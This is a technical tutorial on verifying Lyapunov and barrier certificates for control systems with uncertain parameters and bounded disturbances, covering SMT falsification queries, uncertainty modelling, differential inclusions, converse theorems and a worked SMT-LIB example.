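# Checking Lyapunov and barrier certificates against uncertain dynamics and bounded disturbances

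## What a certificate check decides, and what uncertainty changes

Control engineers describe a physical system, such as an aircraft, a robot arm or a power grid, by differential equations. They usually want to know whether the system will settle at its intended operating point and whether it will stay out of dangerous conditions. Simulation checks only the starting points that someone simulates, whereas a certificate covers a whole region of them. A certificate is a function of the system's state that changes in a known direction as the system moves. A Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician who introduced the idea in 1892, proves that a system settles, and a barrier certificate proves that it stays safe. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that both kinds turn a claim about trajectories into inequalities about single states, so nobody has to solve the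 differential equations.

The inequalities still contain the equations, though, and nobody knows the equations of a real plant (the physical system under control) exactly. Parts wear, payloads vary, wind blows, and sometimes the model was itself estimated from data. A check against one fixed set of equations proves a result only for those equations. For the result to apply to the plant, the check has to cover a range of equations that includes the plant's own.

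### The conditions

The state x is the list of numbers that determines the system's condition at one instant. For a pendulum, these are the angle and the angular velocity. The vector field f gives the velocity at which each state changes, so dx/dt = f(x), and a trajectory is a solution of this equation from a given starting state. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that some number L, called a Lipschitz constant of f, satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all states x and y in the region. L limits how much f can change per unit of distance between states, and Lipschitz continuity ensures that only one trajectory leaves each starting state.

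An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = 0, where the system rests. The sublevel set of a function V at level c is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

A function V is a Lyapunov function for the equilibrium x* on a region D if

- V(x*) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,
- V'(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in D.

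Here V' is the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x, which the chain rule gives from the gradient of V and the vector field. The conditions prove stability because V behaves like an energy that falls along every trajectory and is zero only at the equilibrium, so a trajectory that remains in D must converge to the equilibrium.

The condition "remains in D" is needed because a trajectory can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere in it. Edwards and colleagues therefore look for a sublevel set of V that lies inside the region where the conditions hold. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to increase. The set is forward invariant, and every trajectory in it converges to the equilibrium, so it is a region of attraction.

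One scalar system is small enough to work by hand: dx/dt = −a·x + x³ + w, where a is a coefficient that should equal 1 and w is an outside push that should be absent. Setting a = 1 and w = 0 gives the nominal dynamics, the single set of equations that results when every uncertain quantity takes its expected value:

dx/dt = −x + x³.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, use the same equation as an example. It has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1, and exactly the states strictly between −1 and 1 converge to 0. Take V = x²/2. Its gradient is x, so

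V' = x·(−x + x³) = −x² + x⁴ = −x²·(1 − x²),

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1. Every sublevel set of V at a level below 1/2 is an interval inside (−1, 1), and so a region of attraction. In this case the certificate loses nothing, because the intervals grow to fill the true domain as the level approaches 1/2.

For safety the engineer names a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states. A function B is a barrier certificate if

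- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- B'(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A trajectory from an initial state to an unsafe one would have to cross B = 0 from below, but B is always decreasing there.

The strict inequality in the last condition is needed. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) states the condition as B' ≤ 0, which admits false certificates. For example, let dx/dt = 1 and B = x³, with −1 as the initial state and 1 as the unsafe state. B is zero only at x = 0, where B' = 3x² = 0, so all the conditions hold in the weaker form. Yet the trajectory reaches the unsafe state after two units of time. Another way to repair the condition is to impose a requirement on the whole safe set instead of only on its boundary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*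 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and requires ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x) throughout the set, for some constant α > 0. Along a trajectory that starts with h > 0, h then stays at or above its initial value times e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero.

### Why samples are not enough

There is no general method for constructing a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear system, and many researchers now train a neural network as the candidate. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) sample states at random and adjust the network's weights until V > 0 and V' < 0 at every sample. The trained function satisfies these conditions at finitely many points, but a proof of stability requires them at all the points in between too.

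Their worked example is the planar system dx/dt = −x + x·y, dy/dt = −y on the disc of radius 100. The first network they trained satisfied the conditions at all the initial random points, but a solver found a state where V did not decrease. They added this state to the samples and retrained, and the solver found a different state that violated the conditions. The network from the next round passed.

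A hand calculation on the same system shows how easily samples miss such states. A network of their design can represent the candidate V = x² + 2400·y², whose derivative is V' = 2x²·(y − 1) − 4800·y². This derivative is negative on almost the whole disc, but not in two slivers at the rim, near (100, 2) and (−100, 2). Together they cover about one part in 15,000 of the disc's area, so a thousand uniformly random samples would miss both more than nine times in ten. With 2500 in place of 2400, the slivers vanish and the candidate is valid on the entire disc, but a typical sample would find no violation for either function.

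A directed search is better at finding violations than random sampling, but finding none is still not a proof. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) distinguishes "empirical" verification, where a strong gradient-based search finds no violations, from formal verification, where a verifier establishes the condition throughout the domain. Empirical verification scales better to large systems. Samples can support a proof if they come with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the vector field can change between samples. However, the samples must be dense, and *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) notes that the number of evenly spaced samples tends to be huge.

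### The falsification query

A computer cannot test infinitely many states one by one. The usual way round this is to ask for a counterexample instead. The Lyapunov conditions, apart from V(x*) = 0, say that for every x in D other than x*, V(x) > 0 and V'(x) < 0. Their negation is the falsification query:

does any x in D other than x* have V'(x) ≥ 0 or V(x) ≤ 0?

Abate and colleagues split the query at the "or" and send each half to the solver separately, since a solution to either half shows that the candidate is invalid. The query for a barrier certificate similarly has three parts: an initial state with B > 0, an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, or any state with B = 0 and B' ≥ 0.

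The query typically goes to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula, here one about real numbers, has a solution. If the solver returns "unsat", no solution exists, and because the query is the exact negation of the condition, the condition holds at every state in D. Edwards and colleagues base their whole method on the fact that a sound solver never returns "unsat" when a solution exists. For the scalar example on |x| ≤ 0.9, the decrease query asks for a nonzero x in that range with −x² + x⁴ ≥ 0. Dividing by x² leaves x² ≥ 1, which is impossible in that range, so the correct answer is "unsat".

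Polynomial queries like this one have exact decision procedures, and the solver Z3 implements them. A pendulum already puts a sine into the formula, and with sines the general problem is undecidable: no program can answer every such query correctly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, found a way to live with this. The user picks a small positive number δ, the solver precision. The solver then returns one of two answers:

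- "unsat": the query has no solution;
- "δ-sat": the δ-weakening of the query has a solution.

Gao and colleagues weaken an inequality g(x) ≥ 0 by rewriting it as g(x) − v = 0, with a new variable v ≥ 0, and letting the equation be off by up to δ. In effect, g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. This makes the problem decidable for bounded variables and a wide class of functions, including exponentials and sines. The solver dReal works on this principle.

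An "unsat" answer applies to the original query, with no tolerance, and is as good as a proof on paper. A "δ-sat" answer means only that the condition fails somewhere or comes within δ of failing, so it neither refutes nor verifies the certificate. If the original query has no solution but its weakening has one, the solver may correctly return either answer.

Cao and colleagues took 81 certificates that their system had fully verified and split them into 296 inequalities. SMT solvers returned "unsat" for 253, δ-sat for 8, and timed out on 13; the other 22 went straight to the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs line by line. Lean eventually confirmed all 8 of the δ-sat inequalities, so each of those answers was a false alarm. The set contained only certificates that passed in the end, so it can't be used to estimate how often δ-sat is a false alarm in general. Exact methods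 avoid false alarms for some classes of function. *Hyperlyve* (2026) checks networks built from ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, without producing false counterexamples.

Most of these tools use some form of branch-and-bound. The program computes a guaranteed bound on the expression over a whole box of states. If the bound has the right sign, the box is verified. If not, the program cuts the box in two and checks each half, where the bound is usually tighter. For example, a crude upper bound for −x² + x⁴ on the interval from 0.5 to 0.9 combines the smallest x² with the largest x⁴. This gives −0.25 + 0.6561 = 0.4061, which is positive, so the check is inconclusive even though the true values are all negative. Cutting the interval at 0.7 gives upper bounds of −0.0099 on the left part, which is now verified, and 0.1661 on the right. Further cuts at 0.8 and 0.85 bring every remaining bound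 below zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, replaces the crude bound with linear functions that lie provably below or above the expression, and processes tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. If it neither verifies every box nor finds a counterexample within its time limit, it returns "unknown".

This procedure has trouble near the equilibrium. On a box from 0 to s the crude bound is s⁴, which is positive however small s is, so the cutting never ends. The δ allowance also causes problems there. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the value Peruffo and colleagues used, −x² + x⁴ is within the tolerance for all |x| up to about 0.001, so dReal may return δ-sat even for a valid V. A common remedy is to leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of the query. Li and colleagues check decrease only between an inner and an outer sublevel set, check also that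 the vector field does not point out of the box, and conclude that trajectories from the outer set enter the inner one in finite time. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) also covers the inner part with a separate analytical bound, so that the two results together prove convergence to the origin.

### From one vector field to a set of them

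Everything so far concerns a single f. Suppose that a solver has returned "unsat" for the scalar example on 0 < |x| ≤ 0.9, but the plant's coefficient a is really 0.8. At x = 0.9, the nominal equation gives V' = −0.81 + 0.6561 = −0.1539, while the plant has V' = −0.648 + 0.6561 = +0.0081. The plant's state moves outward from 0.9, slowly at first and then faster as the cubic term grows, and never returns. The proof is valid for dx/dt = −x + x³, but the plant follows dx/dt = −0.8x + x³. A smaller δ or a more careful solver would not have helped, because the query, the arithmetic and the logic were all correct.

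The remedy is to put the other equations into the condition. Let p stand for everything uncertain, whatever its type, and let P be the set of values that the engineer allows for it. The vector field becomes f(x, p), and the decrease condition becomes

∇V(x)·f(x, p) < 0 for every x in the region and every p in P.

In this robust condition, V does not depend on p, so the same function must work for every allowed equation. A separate Lyapunov function for each equation is not enough. Barrier certificates extend in the same way. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) replaces the single velocity f(x) with a ball of velocities around it and defines a robust barrier function with respect to every motion the ball permits.

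*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) has an example in which one spacecraft pursues another. The target's thrust enters the equations as a disturbance, and only its maximum size is known. The certificate bounds V after each step for every admissible thrust, and a lemma extends the bound to arbitrary sequences of thrusts. The result covers every evasive strategy within the thrust limit, whereas a simulator can test only as many as time allows.

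Uncertainty adds real variables to the solver's query, but the query is still a plain search for a solution. To check that the condition holds for every x and every p, the solver looks for a single pair (x, p) for which it fails. Li and colleagues check their disturbed systems this way, using the same verifier as before, over all pairs (x, w) from a box of states and a box of disturbances. The queries that Cao and colleagues send to their solvers also treat state and parameter variables alike.

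This convenience depends on the certificate and the controller being fixed before the check begins. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether each state has some control input that makes V decrease. The statement is then "for every x there exists a u", and its negation, "there exists an x such that for every u", still mixes the two quantifiers. A search for the coefficients of V has the same difficulty, because the coefficients must work for every state. A solver built for plain existence questions cannot take such queries directly. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) develops separate procedures for them, which combine interval methods with counterexample-guided synthesis and numerical optimisation. The train-and-check loop of Abate and colleagues avoids mixing the quantifiers by freezing the network before each solver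 call.

The new variables need finite ranges because the decidability result of Gao and colleagues covers only bounded variables. An uncertain coefficient therefore has to enter the query as an interval. Cao and colleagues could not give dReal one of their barrier inequalities, which contained a cosine, because its states ranged over the entire plane. In the scalar example, a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and |w| ≤ 0.1, and the query has three real variables, x, a and w, where the nominal query had only x.

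## Choosing and stating the uncertainty model

The intervals for a and w are assumptions about the plant that the solver does not check. If they are too narrow, the proof may not apply to the plant, and if they are too wide, a good certificate may fail because the check includes equations that the plant never follows. The uncertainty model states these assumptions in full, specifying what may differ from the nominal dynamics, by how much, and how quickly it may change.

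### What is uncertain and where it enters

A constant parameter, such as the mass of a robot arm, has one true value that nobody knows exactly. A disturbance, such as wind, comes from outside the system and may change at every instant. An actuator may deliver slightly more or less force than the controller commanded, and a sensor may report the state with a slight error. The equations may also have the wrong form, because the engineer left out friction or fitted a neural network to data.

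The effect on V' depends on where the uncertain quantity enters the equations. In the scalar example, a multiplies x, so it has no effect at x = 0, and the origin is an equilibrium for every a. The disturbance w is a separate added term, so it still acts at x = 0. With a = 0.8 and a constant w = 0.1, the system comes to rest near x = 0.128 instead of 0. Because no certificate can prove convergence to the origin for such a system, the most it can prove is that trajectories settle into a neighbourhood of the origin, called the residual set.

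If dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the command and g(x) is its effect on each state variable, then an actuator error e in the delivered command adds g(x)·e to dx/dt. On a motor-driven pendulum, this term directly changes only the angular acceleration, so a model that also adds the error to the equation for the angle includes more uncertainty than it needs to. A measurement error changes the command that the controller computes. If the controller multiplies the measured angle by 20 N·m per radian, a sensor error of 0.01 radians has the same effect as an actuator error of 0.2 N·m.

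An outdated measurement can similarly be treated as a perturbation of the nominal dynamics. *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Ghanbarpour, 2022) studies a controller that holds its command constant between readings of the state. If the last reading was y and the state has since moved to x, the plant receives the command meant for y. The paper treats the resulting difference in velocity as the perturbation. It is zero at the moment of the reading and can grow as x moves away from y, so a limit on the perturbation becomes a limit on the time between readings.

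If the equation itself is wrong, varying a single coefficient cannot represent the error. The usual choice is to add an unknown error term to the model and limit its size by a model-error bound ε over a stated region. A later section covers how to obtain ε.

### The shape of the set

The simplest set is a box, with one interval for each uncertain quantity. It suits unrelated quantities, and a solver accepts it directly as bounds on variables. When the quantities are linked, the box can include combinations of values that cannot occur.

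Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The equation for its angle θ is

θ'' = −(g/l)·sin θ + u/(m·l²),

with gravity g = 9.81 m/s², length l, mass m and motor torque u. Suppose that l lies between 0.9 and 1.1 m and m between 0.9 and 1.1 kg. The coefficient g/l then ranges from 8.92 to 10.90, and 1/(m·l²) from 0.75 to 1.37. It is tempting to put these two intervals into the query as independent variables. But both coefficients depend on l. A pendulum with g/l = 8.92 is 1.1 m long, and to have 1/(m·l²) = 1.37 as well it would need a mass of about 0.60 kg, far below the stated range. The pendulums within the stated ranges fill exactly one third of the rectangle.

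A certificate that passes on the whole rectangle is valid for all of these pendulums, so the independent intervals are sound. They are also conservative, because a certificate may fail at a corner that corresponds to no real pendulum. Making l and m the variables and writing the coefficients as expressions in them describes the real pairs exactly, but makes the query more nonlinear. Another option is a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. The polygon with corners (8.91, 0.74), (8.91, 0.92), (10.90, 1.38) and (10.90, 1.11) contains every real pair of coefficients, and its area is only about 9 percent larger than that of the set of real pairs.

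Trimming the set by eye is risky, though. An engineer might compute the coefficients of the four extreme pendulums (short or long, light or heavy) and join the four points with straight lines, but the true set has a curved lower edge that extends below this polygon. For example, a pendulum with l = 1 m and m = 1.1 kg has coefficients 9.81 and 0.909, while the polygon's lower edge at 9.81 is at 0.918. A check over the polygon is unsound because it leaves out this real pendulum and can therefore produce a false proof. Including impossible combinations is safer, since at worst it makes the check fail.

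For an error with several components and no known structure, the natural set is a norm ball, which contains all errors e with |e| ≤ ε. The statement has to name the norm. If measurements limit the magnitude of each component to 0.1, the errors fill a box whose corners lie at Euclidean distance 0.141 from the centre in two dimensions and 0.346 in twelve. A check over the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 therefore misses those corners.

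The bound may also depend on the state. In the scalar example, the true velocity differs from the nominal one by (1 − a)·x + w, whose magnitude is at most 0.2·|x| + 0.1. A constant bound of 0.28 is therefore also sound on |x| ≤ 0.9, but it allows an error of 0.28 at the origin, where the real limit is 0.1. With V = x²/2, the constant bound leaves decrease unproved for |x| up to about 0.31, compared with 0.128 for the state-dependent bound. A constant bound is easier to state and estimate, and it is often all that the data support. When the error is known to shrink near the equilibrium, a state-dependent bound is worth using.

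### How fast the uncertain quantities may change

Suppose the robust condition holds for every a in [0.8, 1.2], and let a vary with time in any way inside this interval. At each instant, the solver's check covers the current pair of state x(t) and coefficient a(t), so V is falling. V does not depend on a, so a change in a does not itself change the value of V. The check therefore covers time-varying coefficients as well as constant ones, including a coefficient that jumps between 0.8 and 1.2 a thousand times a second.

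If the coefficient is really constant, this is more than the engineer needs, and the surplus can cost the certificate. Consider the system

dx/dt = −0.1x + p·y, dy/dt = −(11 − p)·x − 0.1y,

where p lies between 1 and 10. For each constant p, the function V = (11 − p)·x² + p·y² satisfies V' = −0.2·V, so the system settles at the origin. But suppose that p may jump. Start at (1, 0) with p = 1, switch to p = 10 when x reaches 0, switch back when y reaches 0, and continue in this way. Each quarter turn takes about half a second and multiplies the distance from the origin by about 3. No V that is independent of p can pass the robust check here, because it would prove that this runaway motion settles.

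The function above is a parameter-dependent certificate, V(x, a) in general. It has to satisfy the decrease condition for every allowed a, but its shape may change with a. When a itself moves, the chain rule adds a term:

V' = ∇V(x, a)·f(x, a) + (∂V/∂a)·a'.

For a constant parameter the new term is zero. Otherwise the engineer needs a bound on the rate a' and adds a' to the query as a variable. In the example the new term is (y² − x²)·p'. Since |y² − x²| is at most V for p between 1 and 10, V keeps falling as long as |p'| stays below 0.2 per second. The system is thus stable when p is constant or varies slowly, but unstable for some fast variations. An uncertainty model that gives only the interval for p does not distinguish these cases.

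Oliveira, Bliman and Peres (2008), in *Robust LMIs with parameters in multi-simplex*, build V in this way for linear systems with uncertain coefficients. For constant parameters, they prove that if the system is stable for every allowed value, some V that is quadratic in the state and polynomial in the parameters certifies its stability. For parameters with a rate bound, their conditions are sufficient but may fail for some stable systems. They leave a parameter out of V when its rate of change has no known bound. They also warn against describing constant and varying parameters by a single polytope with new coordinates. If one original parameter may change arbitrarily fast, every new coordinate must be treated as changing arbitrarily fast, and the analysis can no longer use the fact that the other original parameters are constant.

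A parameter-dependent V would not help in the scalar example. With one state variable, any V that grows with |x| decreases exactly when x moves towards 0, so the single function V = x²/2 covers every variation of a within the interval.

Barrier certificates involve the same choice, which goes back to their first worst-case form. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) turned functions they had earlier used to test nonlinear models into a method for proving safety. They put a disturbance d with values in a set D into the vector field and required the condition on B' to hold for every d in D. They note that this allows d to vary arbitrarily fast. For constant or slowly varying uncertainty, they suggest a less conservative certificate B(x, d), again with an extra term for the rate of d.

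Their first theorem uses the unsound weak inequality on the boundary, but their second version requires B' ≤ 0 at every state and is sound. The second version also has a computational advantage, because any weighted average of two valid certificates is valid, so convex optimisation can search for one. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presents this worst-case method together with a probabilistic one.

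### Differential inclusions

There is a compact way to write all of this without naming the uncertain quantities. At each state, collect every velocity that the uncertainty model allows into a set F(x), and write

x' ∈ F(x), with F(x) = {f(x, p) : p in P}.

This is a differential inclusion. A solution is a continuous curve whose velocity lies in F(x(t)) at almost every time t. In the scalar example, for x ≥ 0, F(x) is the interval from −1.2x + x³ − 0.1 to −0.8x + x³ + 0.1. The robust condition becomes ∇V(x)·v < 0 for every v in F(x).

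Two uncertainty models with the same F give the same robust condition for a single V. The box for a and w gives the same F as the error bound 0.2·|x| + 0.1, so the engineer can use whichever is easier to encode. But F(x) does not record which p produced each velocity, so a solution may use a = 0.8 now and a = 1.2 a moment later. The inclusion therefore allows every constant parameter to vary arbitrarily fast. To keep a parameter constant, the engineer can add it to the state with the equation a' = 0. A parameter-dependent V(x, a) is then an ordinary function of the larger state.

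An inclusion limits the velocity at each instant. Some model errors need a different kind of limit because they have memory: a flexible arm that the model treats as rigid stores energy as it bends and releases it later. Prajna and Jadbabaie cover such cases with a bound on an accumulated quantity. They assume that the integral of some function φ(x, d) from time 0 to any later time is non-negative. With φ = x² − d², for example, the accumulated d² never exceeds the accumulated x², although d may be large at a single moment. The certificate must then satisfy

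∇B(x)·f(x, d) + σ·φ(x, d) ≤ 0

for every state and every d, with some constant σ ≥ 0. Integrating along a trajectory shows that B can never rise above its initial value, because the φ term contributes nothing positive to the change in B.

### When a robust barrier exists

A search for a certificate may fail because the search was poor or because no certificate exists. Converse theorems start from safety and derive a certificate. For safety without perturbations, the converse is false. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022) gives a counterexample, a planar system with a smooth vector field in which the state circles the origin while its distance r from it grows at a rate proportional to r²·sin²(1/r). This rate is zero on infinitely many circles that shrink towards the origin, and trajectories between neighbouring circles spiral outwards.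 If the origin is the only initial state and every other state is unsafe, the system is safe, because a trajectory that starts at the origin stays there.

No continuous function B of the state alone that is non-increasing along trajectories can prove that this system is safe. Such a B would have to be positive on every circle and at least as large on each circle as on the next one out. By continuity, it would then be positive at the origin too, but a barrier must be at most zero at an initial state. Maghenem and Sanfelice show that safe systems have barriers B(t, x) that also depend on time, provided the initial set is closed and the dynamics meet mild conditions.

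The example is fragile, because the slightest push moves the state off the origin and into the unsafe set. Robust safety excludes such cases. Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, defines an ε-solution as a curve with |x'(t) − f(x(t))| ≤ ε at all times. A system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, no ε-solution from an initial state reaches an unsafe one. Ratschan proves that a robustly safe system with a smooth vector field has a barrier certificate if two further conditions hold:

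- the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint, so the two sets do not even touch at their edges;
- the set of safe states is bounded.

Maghenem and Ghanbarpour remove the second condition. They let the margin ε(x) vary with the state, so it may shrink towards zero far away, and they model the dynamics as a differential inclusion ẋ ∈ F(x) instead of a single vector field. They assume that F is continuous and that each F(x) is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. If the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are also disjoint, robust safety implies that a smooth barrier exists. For a bounded safe set, they use this barrier to schedule when the controller described earlier takes readings, with a guaranteed minimum time between them.

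These theorems produce a barrier for the unperturbed F, but an engineer who has chosen ε wants one that is valid for the perturbed system. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* comes closest to providing one. It shows that if the system is safe under all perturbations up to ε, then for every smaller ε' there is a barrier that is valid under all perturbations up to ε'. The theorem assumes that the closures of the unsafe set and the set reachable under ε are disjoint, and that either this reachable set is bounded or f is globally Lipschitz.

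A variant of an example in that paper shows why some slack is necessary. Suppose dx/dt = −x + d with |d| ≤ 0.2, the initial set is |x| ≤ 0.1, and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 0.2. The system is safe because the state can approach 0.2 but never reach it. However, no barrier can prove this, because it would have to be zero somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, and d = 0.2 would push the state outwards across that point. With |d| ≤ 0.19, B = x² − 0.195² is a valid barrier.

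For stability, the same paper recalls a classical theorem that a closed set is robustly asymptotically stable under perturbations up to ε if and only if a single Lyapunov function V satisfies the decrease condition for all of those perturbations. Using a single V is therefore not conservative, in principle, when the perturbations can vary arbitrarily fast, but it is conservative when the true uncertainty varies more slowly.

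The slack is unnecessary over a finite time. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Finite-time Safety Verification of Continuous-time Perturbed Deterministic Systems* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a time-dependent barrier exists if and only if the system is safe under every disturbance signal up to the chosen time. In this result, the disturbance enters linearly and takes values in a closed, bounded, convex set, the initial set is closed and bounded, and the safe set is open and bounded.

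Requiring robust safety can also be too strict. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) considers a cart that starts at rest at x = 0 and accelerates forwards, with x < 0 unsafe. The cart never enters the unsafe region, but any constant backward error in its velocity, however small, takes it there at once, because its speed is still zero. If the error starts at zero and grows slowly enough with time, the cart stays safe. The paper defines a weaker notion of robustness that the cart satisfies. It proves that, for polynomial equations, bounded sets and a bounded time, an algorithm can find a formal proof of safety for every system that is robust in this sense.

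All these results concern whether a barrier exists. They do not bound the polynomial degree or network size that a barrier needs, so a failed check of one candidate is weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

### Bounds or probabilities

A set treats all its members alike, although some may be far less likely than others. An engineer can instead give the disturbance a probability distribution and prove an upper bound on the chance of reaching the unsafe set, as *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) does. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) design controllers and barriers for discrete-time linear systems. They guarantee safety for all time when disturbances are bounded, but only a probability of safety over a finite time when disturbances are unbounded, as with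 Gaussian noise. Cutting the Gaussian off at three standard deviations does not restore the guarantee for all time, because about 0.27 percent of values lie outside that range. A disturbance that takes 100 independent values a second would leave the range about once every four seconds.

An assumed disturbance distribution is often harder to defend than a bound. Wu, Wagner and colleagues argue in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) that guarantees based on a distribution can fail when the real one differs, and that worst-case sets are often too conservative. One of their methods imposes the barrier condition only for recorded samples of the disturbance. The resulting guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with a stated confidence, up to a stated probability of failure. It requires future disturbances to come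 from the same distribution as the samples. When physics or a design limit sets a maximum disturbance, a bounded set gives a stronger guarantee and requires a weaker assumption.

### Writing the model down

A reader of the finished proof should be able to tell which plants it covers without asking the person who ran the solver. For this the written model needs:

- the uncertain quantities and the places where they enter the equations, including any relation between them, such as a shared length;
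- the units, since a bound of 0.1 on a torque and a bound of 0.1 on an acceleration are different assumptions;
- the set, and for a vector the norm that measures it;
- the region of states in which the bounds hold, which must contain every state that the check covers;
- the time behaviour of each quantity: constant, limited in rate (with the limit), or arbitrary;
- the source of each number, such as a manufacturing tolerance, a test series or a computed error bound.

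Recording the source of each interval matters most when something changes. If a supplier widens the tolerance on a part, the engineer can find the interval that depends on it and repeat the check. Without the record, the engineer can't tell whether the plant still belongs to the set.

The scalar example has no physical units, and its numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that the intervals for a and w hold for |x| ≤ 0.9, and that a and w are independent and can change arbitrarily fast. The disturbance bound w̄ is the limit on |w|.

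## Writing the robust condition with the uncertain quantities as variables

The most direct way to check a robust condition is to give the solver every uncertain quantity as a variable, with the range that the uncertainty model allows. The engineer then does not need to know the worst-case values, because the search covers every allowed value.

### From the model to a query

For a decrease condition the procedure has six steps:

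1. Declare a real variable for each state variable and each uncertain quantity.
2. Add the bounds: the region of states and the uncertainty model. Relations between quantities belong here too. The pendulum whose length affects two coefficients gets the variables l and m, with the coefficients written in terms of them.
3. Differentiate V and substitute the vector field, uncertain quantities included, into V' = ∇V(x)·f(x, p).
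4. Negate the condition. V' < 0 has to hold for all values, so the query asks for V' ≥ 0.
5. Exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium in which decrease cannot hold.
6. Submit the formula.

In the scalar example, V' = x·(−a·x + x³ + w). The query below is in SMT-LIB, an input language that most SMT solvers accept. Each operator comes before its arguments, and the text after a semicolon is a comment.

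```
(set-logic QF_NRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)                        ; state
(declare-fun a () Real)                        ; uncertain coefficient
(declare-fun w () Real)                        ; disturbance
(assert (and (<= (- 0.82) x) (<= x 0.82)))     ; region
(assert (and (<= 0.8 a) (<= a 1.2)))           ; uncertainty model
(assert (and (<= (- 0.1) w) (<= w 0.1)))
(assert (>= (* x x) 0.0169))                   ; leave out |x| < 0.13
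(assert (>= (* x (+ (- (* a x)) (* x x x) w)) 0))   ; V' >= 0
(check-sat)
```

A solution to all the assertions would be a triple (x, a, w) within the bounds at which V does not decrease. The correct answer is "unsat", meaning that no such triple exists. The other Lyapunov condition, V(x) > 0, contains no uncertain quantity, so its query is the same as for the nominal dynamics.

Two mistakes in the encoding can make a bad certificate look good. If the engineer forgets the negation and asserts V' < 0, a "sat" answer means only that V decreases for some state and some values of the uncertain quantities. If the bounds contradict each other, for example because someone typed the limits of a in the wrong order, the answer is "unsat" whatever V is. To check for the second mistake, the engineer can delete the assertion about V' and run the query again, and the solver should then find a solution.

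Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, send dReal a query of the same shape for a neural network V. They use it to search for a state outside a small ball around the origin, but inside a sublevel set of V, where V' + κ·|x|² ≥ 0 for some constant κ > 0. The sublevel set replaces the box, so an "unsat" answer applies directly to a set that trajectories cannot leave. The term κ·|x|² adds a margin to the decrease condition. Their query contains only the nominal dynamics, and a separate argument uses the margin to absorb the model error. To make the query itself robust, one would declare the error as another variable and add it to the vector field. Query size matters in practice, as they could run dReal only on a simplified version of their problem.

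### The range over which V decreases

The scalar example is simple enough to check the solver's answer by hand. For a given x, V' is largest when a = 0.8 and when w has size 0.1 and the same sign as x. Then

V' = |x|·(|x|³ − 0.8|x| + 0.1),

so the robust condition reduces to |x|³ − 0.8|x| + 0.1 < 0. This holds for about 0.128 < |x| < 0.823. The limits 0.13 and 0.82 in the query lie just inside this range, and between them V' is never above −0.00023. With a solver precision of δ = 10⁻⁶ the solver must therefore return "unsat", but with δ = 0.001 it may return δ-sat.

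For the nominal dynamics, V decreases for 0 < |x| < 1. If only a is uncertain, the condition is −0.8x² + x⁴ < 0, which holds for 0 < |x| < 0.894. Adding the disturbance lowers the outer limit to 0.823 and makes the condition fail near the origin.

The lower outer limit means a smaller region of attraction. This loss comes from the dynamics rather than from the choice of V, since a plant with a = 0.8 and w = 0.1 moves outwards from any state a little above 0.824.

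The hole appears because the decrease, −0.8x², is quadratic in x, whereas the disturbance term, which can reach 0.1|x|, is linear. When x is close enough to zero, the disturbance term can therefore exceed the decrease. No other choice of V closes the hole, because any nonzero w moves the state away from the origin. A more precise solver does not close it either, because the hole depends on the disturbance bound rather than on the solver's arithmetic, unlike the small neighbourhood that the nominal query left out.

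### Settling near the equilibrium

To state precisely that trajectories settle into a residual set, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the standard definition. The solutions of a system are uniformly ultimately bounded if there are positive numbers b and c such that, for every starting distance s below c, there is a time T with the following property:

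if |x(t₀)| ≤ s, then |x(t)| ≤ b for all t ≥ t₀ + T.

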